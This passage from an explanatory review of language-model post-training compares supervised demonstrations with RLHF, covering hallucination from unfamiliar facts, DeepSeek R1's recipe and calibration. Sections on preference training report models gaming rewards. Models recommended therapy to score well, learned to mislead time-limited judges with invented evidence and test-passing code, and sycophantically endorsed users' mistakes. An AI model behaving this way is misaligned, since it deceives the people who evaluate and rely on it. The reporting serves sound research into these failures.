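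The starting model still drew on some human examples. The conversations in the prompt are demonstrations, although only as many as fit. The distillation text also included answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, but the loss trained the model to match the prompted model's probabilities on that text rather than to copy the answers.

Crowdworkers then chatted with the models and chose between two replies at each turn. They made 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness using only the distilled model, so it was already good enough to give them meaningful choices. They made another 52,000 using a system that generated several replies, most often 16, and kept the one with the highest reward. A further 22,000 used models trained with RLHF, which Anthropic retrained roughly every week on the new data. A separate set of about 44,000 comparisons came from attempts to provoke harmful replies.

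Crowdworkers clearly preferred the RLHF models to the distilled one. They also preferred the final model's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, although Bai and colleagues warn that this may not reflect performance on real tasks. The result shows that an assistant can become very helpful without thousands of labeler-written answers if training starts from a model that already behaves somewhat like an assistant.

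One weakness came from judging only what the model produced. In the harmlessness conversations, crowdworkers chose the more harmful reply at each turn, so the conversations became steadily worse. The models could learn from this data what to avoid, but it contained few good replies to harmful requests, such as an explanation of why a request was dangerous. Earlier versions of the models learned an easier way to score well, which was to recommend therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Demonstrations could have supplied the missing replies. Bai and colleagues instead proposed asking crowdworkers to choose the best reply, which would help only if the models sometimes produced a good one.

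Comparing this assistant with InstructGPT doesn't isolate the effect of demonstrations, because too much else differed. Anthropic used a different base model, less than a third the size of the largest GPT-3, and trained it on conversations. Its reward model had up to 52 billion parameters, compared with 6 billion for InstructGPT's. Anthropic also trained for harmlessness and collected new comparisons throughout. Its KL penalty coefficient was 0.001, a twentieth of OpenAI's default, and Bai and colleagues suspected that the penalty was unnecessary.

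Even the two companies' results on standard tests are hard to compare. Anthropic's 13- and 52-billion-parameter models generally improved after RLHF, without the pretraining text that OpenAI added to limit its losses. This doesn't establish that demonstrations caused InstructGPT's losses, because Anthropic's smaller models got worse too and the companies used different tests. Many of Anthropic's were multiple choice, where a wordy style lowers scores less than it does on tests that compare an answer with a short reference.

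Bai and colleagues believe that the only essential steps are collecting human feedback, training a reward model on it, and running reinforcement learning. Their results are consistent with this, but testing it would require applying the same preference training to the plain base model, the distilled model and a model trained on labeler-written answers.

### Preference training on recent base models

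Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) came much closer to that test with smaller models in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*. They applied reinforcement learning directly to two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and to versions that had first gone through SFT. Training used GRPO, an existing reward model trained on preferences, and about 7,500 prompts from people's real conversations with chatbots. The base models were also given a fixed introduction describing the text as a conversation between a user and an assistant.

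For the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) versions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote answers to 6,000 other prompts. The experiment therefore measures how much it helps to start with a strong model's answers, and does not test answers written by people.

The table shows results for ordinary answers and for answers preceded by written reasoning. The reward model did not score the reasoning. "Chat" is the average of three benchmarks judged by language models. It can be negative because one benchmark has a scale from −100 to 100. "All" also includes creative writing, following exact instructions and two knowledge tests.

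| Training | Llama, chat | Llama, all | Qwen, chat | Qwen, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with introduction | −28.4 | 3.4 | −19.8 | 11.9 |
| SFT | 7.1 | 28.3 | 12.0 | 29.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 9.8 | 25.4 | 23.5 | 33.5 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 32.1 | 40.5 | 31.0 | 38.7 |
| Reinforcement learning only, with reasoning | 15.6 | 28.7 | 29.0 | 36.4 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning, with reasoning | 35.4 | 42.1 | 34.7 | 40.2 |
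| Developer's own chat model | 10.1 | 30.8 | 23.1 | 35.0 |

Direct reinforcement learning on preferences works here. Llama's base model rarely gave a good answer, winning only 1.7% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, but reinforcement learning alone raised its win rate to 29.8%. Reinforcement learning alone also beat SFT alone on the chat average for both models.

But starting with SFT worked even better in every comparison. In the runs without reasoning, it added about 22 points to Llama's chat score after reinforcement learning and 7.5 points to Qwen's. Llama gained far more from both kinds of training together than from either alone. It seems to have needed examples before it could benefit fully from the reward model, whereas Qwen was already closer to giving answers worth rewarding.

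Bhaskar and colleagues emphasize that Llama trained without SFT outperformed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's own chat model, which was trained for much longer, on more than 25 million examples. It did so on the chat average, by 15.6 to 10.1, but only when it reasoned first. Without reasoning, it scored 9.8, slightly below Meta's model. Over all seven benchmarks, Meta's model remained ahead, by 30.8 to 28.7, and on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, by 70.0 to 56.2. Preference training on chat prompts taught the base model to chat well but did not replace all of Meta's other training.

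The chat scores also depend heavily on the reward model. With a weaker one, the Llama version that started with SFT and answered without reasoning scored 8.8 on chat instead of 32.1. That was barely above SFT alone, so starting with SFT did not make up for the weaker reward model. Some of the improvement may also be superficial. Models without reasoning learned to exploit features such as bullet lists, and the Llama model trained directly from the base wrote longer answers as training went on.

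### Why DeepSeek added examples after R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a better-known case of reinforcement learning without SFT, but it did not learn from preferences. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained it directly from its V3 base model, using a prompt that told the model to reason in a set format. DeepSeek rewarded correct answers and adherence to that format. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, with later additions) notes that DeepSeek avoided neural reward models at this stage because the model might learn to exploit their errors.

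A program that checks answers is harder to exploit than a learned reward model, but it gives no credit for nearly correct answers, so training works only if the base model already gets some answers right. The program also doesn't measure whether the reasoning is readable.

R1-Zero became good at reasoning, but its output was often hard to read and mixed languages, especially English and Chinese. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek therefore collected thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style and trained the next model, R1, on them before reinforcement learning. Two secondary accounts, *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), add that the examples made early training more stable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* also says that DeepSeek kept the set small to avoid restricting the ways of reasoning the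 model could discover.

DeepSeek needed these examples partly because the reward didn't measure readability. A program gives full marks to a correct solution that mixes English and Chinese, but a person comparing two solutions would probably choose the readable one. DeepSeek also changed the reward to add points for the share of words in the right language. R1-Zero's poor readability is therefore weak evidence that RLHF needs demonstrations, and because its reward was far more reliable than one based on human preferences, its success is equally weak evidence that RLHF can do without them.

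### Are base models free of demonstrations?

Of these systems, only Christiano and colleagues' agents and the Atari agents trained on comparisons alone had certainly seen no examples of their task. The language models had been pretrained on text that contains questions followed by answers, instructions followed by results, and articles followed by summaries. GPT-2 could respond to "TL;DR:" only because it had seen those letters before summaries on the web. In that sense, Ziegler and colleagues' model without supervised training had already learned from demonstrations, though nobody had selected them for quality.

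Newer base models have probably seen more text in which an assistant answers a user. Much of the web now postdates ChatGPT and includes conversations with chatbots, and developers can deliberately add instructions and answers late in pretraining. The introduction that Bhaskar and colleagues gave their base models relies on what the models learned from such text. A model that had never seen a conversation between a user and an assistant would be unable to continue one.

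This may be why Qwen needed SFT less than Llama did. Qwen's base model scored 63.2 on MMLU-Redux with the introduction, compared with 36.6 for Llama's, and was also better at chat. Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that Qwen had received more training aimed at these benchmarks. They do not show what that training contained, so the difference could also come from better general knowledge or familiarity with the answer format.

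"Direct RL on preferences" therefore accurately describes the fine-tuning but not everything the model has learned. A result from a 2025 base model cannot show whether OpenAI could have skipped demonstrations with GPT-3 in 2022. To measure the effect of instruction-like text, researchers would have to pretrain one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus with that text removed, then give both the same preference training.

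### Who writes the answers now

Developers have mostly kept SFT, even though they can sometimes do without it. Bhaskar and colleagues describe a sequence much like InstructGPT's as still the usual one. DeepSeek's published recipe for R1 is more complicated, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls it the de facto reference for training reasoning models. It alternates between the two methods:

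| Stage of R1's training | Source of the answers or rewards |
|---|---|
| SFT | Thousands of long worked examples |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | Rules that check correctness, format and language |
| SFT | About 800,000 answers, mostly from DeepSeek's own models |
| Reinforcement learning on all kinds of request | Rules and reward models trained on preferences |

According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, DeepSeek took about 600,000 of the 800,000 answers from the model that had just been through reinforcement learning, keeping only correct ones. The other 200,000, which covered tasks such as writing, came from the earlier V3 model's SFT data or from V3 itself. By comparison, OpenAI's labelers wrote about 13,000 demonstrations for InstructGPT.

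For InstructGPT, OpenAI used SFT on human answers to give reinforcement learning a good starting point. DeepSeek instead used its later SFT stage to preserve the best results of reinforcement learning and to add skills that its checkable rewards had not covered. A model can therefore go through SFT on hundreds of thousands of answers, very few of them written by people.

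## Do human demonstrations teach a model to make things up?

Demonstrations can contain facts that the labeler knew and the model did not. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Yoav Goldberg each argued that copying such answers teaches a model to state things it has no basis for. Later experiments confirm that training on unfamiliar facts makes models less accurate, but they cast some doubt on the proposed explanation. They also show that developers can prevent much of the drop in accuracy without reinforcement learning.

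### One question, two models

Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, describes the general problem with behavior cloning, or SFT, which is that the model and the person it copies know different things. The person acts confidently on what they know. A model that lacks this knowledge has to guess it, and then acts as if the guess were a fact, with no sign in its output that it guessed. The mismatch can also waste effort, since a model that is better at mental arithmetic than the person it copies will still use a calculator as often as that person did.

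Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied this idea to factual questions in a 2023 talk. According to The Decoder, one of his examples was the question "What was the name of the spin-off movie about Han Solo?", which a labeler answers with "Solo". Suppose two models train on this answer. One model's pretraining text covers the film, and the other's ends before the studio announced the title.

| Labeler's answer | Effect on a model that knows the title | Effect on a model that doesn't |
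|---|---|---|
| "Solo" | It learns to state what it can recall | It learns to give a title it has no basis for |
| "I don't know" | It learns to refuse a question it could answer | It learns to admit a gap |

Neither answer suits both models, and a labeler who sees only the question can't tell which model will train on the answer. "Solo" is true in either case, but it isn't an honest answer from the model that lacks the fact, because that model doesn't represent it as true.

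That model might memorize the title. Goldberg considers this harmless but not very useful, since developers want a model to answer questions that are not in its training data. If it generalizes instead, it learns from many such examples to produce a plausible answer whether or not it knows one. He concludes that developers must use reinforcement learning for questions that rely on recall, because made-up answers will usually score badly.

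The problem can also arise when a model writes the demonstrations. If a small model is trained on a larger model's answers, as Alpaca was, those answers may contain facts that the small model hasn't learned. Schulman predicted that such training would make small models hallucinate more. Goldberg added that they might also learn to refuse questions they could answer, because the larger model had refused them.

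Goldberg writes that the argument "provably holds", but it depends on three premises that experiments can test. The model must have some usable information about which facts it has learned, labelers must be unable to see that information, and the tendency to answer without knowledge must generalize to new questions.

### Can a model tell what it knows?

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested the first premise with Llama 2 7B and trivia questions from TriviaQA. Before fine-tuning, they sampled 12 answers to each question from the model and counted the wrong ones to measure how unfamiliar the question was to it. They then ran SFT on three versions of the data. The first gave the correct answer to every question. The second replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know". The third, a control, had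 the same number of "I don't know" answers, assigned at random.

On new questions, the model trained only on correct answers gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. The model trained to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions gave that reply more often instead. The control model refused about equally often whether or not a question was familiar. Fine-tuning can therefore connect refusal to something in the model that tracks its knowledge, though this could simply be whether the names in a question are common.

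Knowledge is also a matter of degree. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested Google's PaLM 2-S on questions about facts from Wikidata, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They asked each question with ten different prompts, each containing four solved examples, and collected the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples each time. They then sorted the facts into four groups:

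- Highly known facts (24%), where the most likely answer was correct with every prompt.
- Maybe known facts (23%), where it was correct with some prompts.
- Weakly known facts (17%), where it was never correct but a random sample sometimes was.
- Unknown facts (36%), where no answer was ever correct.

For about 40% of these questions, the model could give the correct answer, but not reliably, so it is less obvious what a labeler should write.

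A labeler can't see these categories, as the argument assumes, but a developer can estimate them. This weakens Goldberg's conclusion that developers have to use reinforcement learning because they don't know what a model knows. The estimates take considerable computation, though. Gekhman and colleagues needed 170 answers per question and more than 15 million in all.

Such estimates also show how often ordinary demonstrations go beyond a model's knowledge. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split 3,468 answers that volunteers had written for the Open Assistant project into separate claims. For each claim that required knowledge, they asked the base model Qwen 3 4B several questions about it. The model could consistently recall 79.4% of these claims, so roughly a fifth of the factual content was unfamiliar to this fairly small model.

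### What unfamiliar facts do to accuracy

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, then tested it on other questions. They measured accuracy when it peaked on validation questions (after 5 to 10 passes through the data) and again after 50 passes. The table shows the results of training on a single category of facts. Each cell gives the early and then the late accuracy, in percent.

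| Facts used for training | All test questions | Test questions on highly known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 |

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so stopping early avoided most of the harm. After long training on unknown facts, it got almost half of the questions about highly known facts wrong. Training on "maybe known" facts, rather than the most familiar ones, gave the highest overall accuracy because it taught the model to answer similar questions where its recall was uncertain.

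Gekhman and colleagues also fitted a simple formula to accuracy throughout training:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{known}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{unknown}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, and $N_{known}$ and $N_{unknown}$ count the examples of each kind that the model has learned to answer correctly. If half the examples are unknown, learning all of them lowers accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points. Accuracy with a half-and-half dataset did fall by this much between the early and late tests, from 43.0% to 38.8%. Unknown facts also hurt accuracy on seven kinds of question absent from training, but the coefficient there was only −3.0.

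These experiments used one model and short answers, and training for 50 passes is unusual. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's SFT models for 16 passes, which could be enough to learn many unfamiliar facts, but the datasets and settings are too different to be sure.

Later work found the same harm after much shorter training. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented people, each with a birth year, death year, university and field of study. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-1.5B about some of these people through further pretraining, so they knew which facts were familiar to the model. They then ran SFT for three passes over the training data. When every training question about one attribute concerned unfamiliar people, the model's accuracy on that attribute for familiar people fell by more than half. Its accuracy also fell on the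 other attributes and on questions about the real world.

A small number of unfamiliar facts did little harm when the data also included familiar facts of the same type, but far more when they were the only examples of that type. A few dozen answers written by labelers about medieval trade law, all new to the model, might therefore do more harm than their share of the dataset suggests.

### Does the model learn to guess, or does it forget?

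These results don't quite match Schulman's example. He was concerned with a model that learns to answer questions when it doesn't know the answer. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, the model began to get questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly every time. Partly because the harm spread to unrelated questions, Gekhman and colleagues suggested that the model had learned a general habit of giving answers that weren't based on what it knew.

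Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues argue in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) that the main cause is interference between similar facts. They first reproduced the earlier finding with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Training on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts lowered accuracy on other well-known facts by about 15 points from its peak.

They then trained on invented facts about two kinds of subject. Some had names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", a made-up city in Greece, and others had random strings of letters and digits as names. Only the realistic names caused much forgetting. After learning about Bergadena, the model made errors about real cities such as Milan. With random identifiers, it forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. If the model were learning a habit of answering without knowledge, both kinds should do the same harm,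 since it has no basis for either kind of fact.

This is good evidence that the habit doesn't explain forgetting, but the model may still have the habit. Kaplan and colleagues count an error as a hallucination only if the model previously answered the question correctly, so they don't measure how often it guesses at questions it could never answer.

Kang and colleagues do examine such questions, and their results are closer to the original argument. They reason that a model that can't connect unfamiliar questions to their answers can still reduce its SFT loss by learning how often each answer occurs among them. They tested this on MMLU, whose questions have four options, with training data in which the correct answer was B for half of the unfamiliar questions and C for the other half. Splitting the probability evenly between B and C gives a loss of 0.69 on these questions, compared with 1.39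 for an even guess over all four options. As new questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards B and C, whichever option was correct. The guessing therefore spread to new questions, although all of them came from the same dataset as the training questions.

Another reader of Goldberg's essay objected that fine-tuning all of a model's parameters might simply add "Solo" to what the model knows, as pretraining would. In the main experiment of Kaplan and colleagues, training all the parameters did teach the model about 95% of the new facts. But accuracy on other well-known facts ended at 78%, compared with 96% when they trained only on known facts.

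### Human answers compared with the model's own

If the argument is right, a model should hallucinate less when it trains on answers drawn from its own knowledge. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) first tested this on biographies with Llama 2 7B. They measured accuracy with FActScore, which splits a text into short claims and checks each one against a source such as Wikipedia. The model's biographies were 39.1% accurate when it wrote them without documents and 55.4% accurate when it could consult retrieved documents. Yet SFT on the biographies written with documents produced a slightly less accurate model (35.7%) than SFT on those written without them (37.9%).

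They then trained Llama 2 70B on either human or model-written answers to 3,200 general requests from Open Assistant. The table shows average results for biographies of 183 people and the win rate on AlpacaEval against the model trained on human answers.

| Training answers | Correct facts | False facts | FActScore (%) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model with examples in its prompt) | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1 | not tested |
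| Human | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7 | 50.0 |
| The model's own | 19.6 | 20.6 | 48.5 | 48.1 |
| Its own for factual requests, human for others | 19.9 | 19.5 | 49.5 | 51.2 |

Training on human answers doubled the number of false facts compared with the prompted base model, while training on the model's own answers increased it less. Using human answers only where accuracy didn't matter kept the win rate from falling. But on another set of 141 factual requests, the model trained on human answers had the highest score of the three, by 0.2 points. Lin and colleagues sampled ten of the model's answers per request but used only one human answer, so variety may have contributed to the difference.

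Becker and colleagues could not reproduce the benefit with Qwen 3 4B and much the same human data. Evidence supported 36.0% of the claims in the model's biographies after SFT on human answers, and 34.0% after SFT on its own answers to factual requests. Training a model on its own answers may reinforce any mistakes they contain. This is probably a bigger problem for a model with 4 billion parameters than for one with 70 billion.

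Becker and colleagues ran a more direct test. They varied the share of factual claims in the human answers that the base model could recall, and kept the requests, the number of answers and the number of refusals the same. When the base model could recall all of the claims, 51.8% of the claims in the biographies it wrote after training were supported. The figure fell to 39.5% when it could recall half, and was almost the same, 39.1%, when it could recall none.

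Refusals followed a similar pattern. The model refused to write 214 of 500 biographies when its training answers contained only familiar claims, compared with 13 and 4 in the other two versions. Kang and colleagues' account could explain this. If the only training responses to unfamiliar subjects are refusals, the model learns to refuse by default when asked about other unfamiliar subjects. If the training answers also contain unfamiliar facts, it learns to produce such facts too.

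### Why InstructGPT's results don't settle the matter

OpenAI's tests seem to contradict the argument. On closed-domain tasks, the SFT model invented information less than half as often as InstructGPT. Another reader of Goldberg's essay pointed this out in 2023 and asked for evidence that SFT makes hallucination worse.

On these tasks, the labeler and the model have the same source text, so a good demonstration contains no information the model lacks. Goldberg limited his argument to recalled facts for this reason, and he considers SFT very effective when the text is supplied. InstructGPT's result refutes the broader claim that SFT causes hallucination and RLHF cures it, but it provides no evidence about the Han Solo question, where the model is given no source text.

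TruthfulQA doesn't fill this gap, because it targets misconceptions that a model may have learned thoroughly from pretraining text, while the argument concerns facts the model never learned.

Shorter answers may also explain part of the SFT model's lower rate. If each claim has a 2% chance of being invented, an answer with four claims has about an 8% chance of containing at least one invented claim, and an answer with nine has about a 17% chance. OpenAI did not publish the number of claims per answer, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

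Lin and colleagues did count claims. When they used DPO to train their SFT model further on preferences for helpful answers, false facts per biography rose from 26.8 to 35.0 and correct facts from 21.1 to 24.6. If the share of false facts had stayed the same, the longer biographies would have contained about 33.3 false facts each. Length therefore accounts for roughly 80% of the increase in false facts, and lower accuracy for the rest. By the same calculation, length accounts for nearly two thirds of the extra false facts from training on human answers instead of the model's own.

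Length and unfamiliar facts are connected causes, though, because a longer demonstration is more likely to include facts the model doesn't know. A two-line biography can stick to what someone is famous for, but a full page needs dates, schools and minor works. InstructGPT's short demonstrations had little room for such obscure details.

### Fitting the demonstrations to the model

According to The Decoder, Schulman thought SFT could teach a model to express uncertainty, but that teaching it when to do so would require reinforcement learning. The results with "I don't know" labels suggest that SFT can teach this too, if the developer puts the labels on questions the model can't answer.

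Gekhman and colleagues tried this on the dataset in which half the facts were unknown. The model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. With ordinary labels, it had answered every question and got 43.0% right. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, but correct answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%, so the model had learned to refuse some questions it could have answered. Accuracy on the questions it answered stayed at 61.8% even after 50 passes through the data.

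An "I don't know" label works less well for long answers, where the model may know most of the facts. Becker and colleagues instead compared several ways of editing the demonstrations. The table shows how the resulting models did on 500 biographies.

| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0 |
| Human, without claims to which the model gave low probability | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1 |
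| The model's own, checked against Wikipedia and rewritten | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3 |
| Human, rewritten without claims the model could not recall | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2 |

Removing every claim the model could not recall gave the highest share of supported claims. It cut unsupported claims by about 78%, but it also cut supported claims by about half, and the model refused to write half of the biographies. Removing low-probability claims cut unsupported claims by only about a third but kept almost all the supported ones, so it may be the better choice for a general assistant.

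The strictest method also caused needless refusals. The model refused 30 of the 541 prompts in IFEval, mostly requests for creative writing, which don't depend on recalled facts.

Developers can also keep the same demonstrations and change the training. Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty, similar to the KL penalty in RLHF, for moving away from the outputs of an earlier version of the model. This reduced the loss of accuracy on well-known facts from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned the new facts. Another option was to update only the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. The model then learned to answer questions but learned almost none of the new facts.

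Both methods also worked when training on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, where ordinary SFT did less damage. Accuracy on familiar facts was 82.0% before training, 79.5% after ordinary SFT, 85.2% with the penalty and 86.0% with attention-only training. The AlpacaEval score was 50.5% after ordinary SFT, 52.3% with the penalty and 47.2% with attention-only training. Dang and colleagues found that adding a few familiar facts near the end of training also undid much of the harm.

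*Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (2025), which proposes filtering the training data, says that high-quality answers from people or stronger models teach a model to follow instructions but can also introduce facts the model hasn't learned. Some developers already take this into account. Gekhman and colleagues note that Meta kept Llama 3's instruction-tuning examples consistent with what the model had learned in pretraining. For Google's Gemma 4, the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) says that adding examples of hedging, refusal and attribution to supplied text improved factuality without hurting other results.

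### Reward models have gaps in their knowledge too

Reinforcement learning can have the same mismatch, because a reward model may also have to score claims about facts it hasn't learned. Kang and colleagues trained two reward models from Llama 2 7B to score biographies, using automatic fact-checks as the training signal. They trained one on biographies by GPT-3.5, which often included true facts that Llama 2 had not learned. Because unfamiliar claims could earn high scores in training, this model later overrated false ones. The other was trained on Llama 2's own biographies, in which unfamiliar subjects mostly led to errors, so it scored unfamiliar claims low.

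After SFT on existing biographies, 47% of the model's claims were true. PPO raised this to 53% with the reward model trained on GPT-3.5's biographies and to 64% with the one trained on Llama 2's own. For summaries of film and book plots, the figures were 45%, 54% and 80%. Reinforcement learning helped in every case, but much more when the reward model's training data matched its knowledge. Both reward models used fact-checks, whereas Schulman pointed out that labelers who compare answers may lack the information to verify a claim.

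## Does preference training make answers truer or only more convincing?

Labelers who can't check a claim still have to choose an answer, and the reward model learns from their choice. The reward for a false statement therefore depends on whether a labeler would notice that it is false.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and so does a wrong answer that gets past the judge. A wrong answer that the judge catches costs 3 points, and "I don't know" earns 0. If a model is right with probability $p$ and the judge catches a share $c$ of its errors, the expected reward for answering is

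$$p + (1-p)(1-c) - 3(1-p)c = 1 - 4c(1-p)$$

A model that is right 40% of the time should abstain if the judge catches every error, because answering would earn −1.4 on average. If the judge catches only a fifth of the errors, answering earns 0.52 on average, so the model should guess. Guessing and abstaining break even when the judge catches about 42% of the errors.

The reward depends only on $c(1-p)$, the share of answers that are caught errors. A model can halve that share by making half as many mistakes or by making mistakes that are half as likely to be caught, and the reward is the same either way. On hard questions, the second may be much easier to learn.

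When judges catch most errors, preference training favors true answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists common misconceptions and conspiracy theories among the errors that RLHF and DPO have reduced. Human raters also found a small improvement in InstructGPT's answers to TruthfulQA. Developers can also make errors easier to catch, for example with citations like WebGPT's, which let judges check answers on subjects they didn't know.

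### When judges have little time

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when errors are hard to catch. They trained models on demonstrations, trained the same models further with PPO, and had people judge answers from before and after PPO.

In one task, Llama 2 7B answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and writing an argument for its choice. The researchers ran PPO with two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of such arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena's users. In the other task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs and was rewarded for passing two simple tests, not according to human preferences. The researchers chose this reward because the judges in a pilot study had relied on two or three simple tests of their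 own.

Judges had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and earned more when they were right. In the table, approval is the share of answers that judges considered correct. The last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after PPO.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Judges' error rate (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
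| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. With the reward based on general preferences, the share of errors that judges caught fell from 53% to 30%, counting unsure judges as having caught the error. For the model in the example above, that drop alone would raise the expected reward for guessing from −0.28 to 0.28.

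The model trained only on demonstrations also made up evidence, but this evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and the model sometimes started by defending one answer and finished by defending the other. After PPO, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. One judge cited a series of made-up economic statistics as the reason for agreeing with a wrong answer. Wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, and they tended to pass the tests that judges wrote. One such program passed only 27% of the full set of tests, whereas the earlier model's program passed 58% but failed the judge's first test.

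PPO itself doesn't seem to be the cause. When Wen and colleagues used PPO but rewarded correct answers, accuracy rose and wrong answers misled the judges far less often.

The judges had not become careless either. They used the full three minutes for questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on programs after PPO. But three minutes is too short to read a passage of several thousand words, so the test shows what happens when judges can't check an answer properly. This is realistic for much preference data, since Chatbot Arena users may spend only about a minute on a comparison. The experiment covers two tasks and fairly small models, and the question-answering model always had to choose an answer, so it could not learn to abstain.

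### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as by endorsing a user's mistake. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

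To see whether human preferences encourage this, Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 of the comparisons Anthropic had collected to train its assistant to be helpful. They used GPT-4 to label how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict people's choices from these labels. It was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter preference model (another name for a reward model) trained on the same data.

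Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer people preferred, but truthfulness also raised an answer's probability of being preferred. No single feature changed this probability by more than about six percentage points. People therefore favor both truth and agreement, which conflict only when the user is wrong.

The researchers tested that conflict with 266 misconceptions. In each test, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment, and the preference model used to train Claude 2 chose between an answer that agreed and one that corrected the user. It preferred agreement to a brief correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake, but it still chose agreement 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions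 got harder.

This was a hard test, because the researchers had chosen each agreeing answer as the most highly rated of 4,096 samples, and the crowdworkers had no internet access. But the crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, and a user who does might like being corrected even less.

Optimizing for such preferences had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work that users said they liked and to repeat their factual mistakes. But when the researchers used the same preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated fewer mistakes and agreed with wrong suggestions less often.

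A preference model can also fail to select a truthful answer when one is available. The researchers instructed a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions, and kept the answer that Claude 2's preference model scored highest. That answer was truthful for only about 25% of these misconceptions. An ideal judge that always preferred the truth would have found a truthful answer for about 75%.

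Some of the sycophancy was already present before Claude 2's reinforcement learning began, so preferences cannot be its only source. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, at stages from pretraining through SFT and preference training to release. When the user objected to a correct answer, the base models largely kept it, but every version with any later training sometimes abandoned it. When the objection named another answer, most of these later versions abandoned firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

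This timing suggests that SFT can teach a model to give in before it learns from any comparisons. Preference training could still be partly responsible, because developers often take SFT answers from other models, which may have learned sycophancy from their own preference training.

There is also some doubt about what these tests measure. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, point out that researchers have not evaluated how people perceive the answers. A user who asks "Are you sure?" may want the model to reconsider. Replacing a correct answer with a wrong one is an error however the user perceives it, but softer feedback on a poem might be ordinary politeness.

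### Why post-trained models are overconfident

A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it gives an answer a 70% probability. OpenAI's GPT-4 report showed that the model was less well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after post-training (all training that follows pretraining) than before it.

That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because it has no separate result for a version trained only on demonstrations. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes poor calibration to both instruction tuning and RLHF. It also attributes it partly to the chat format, since instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

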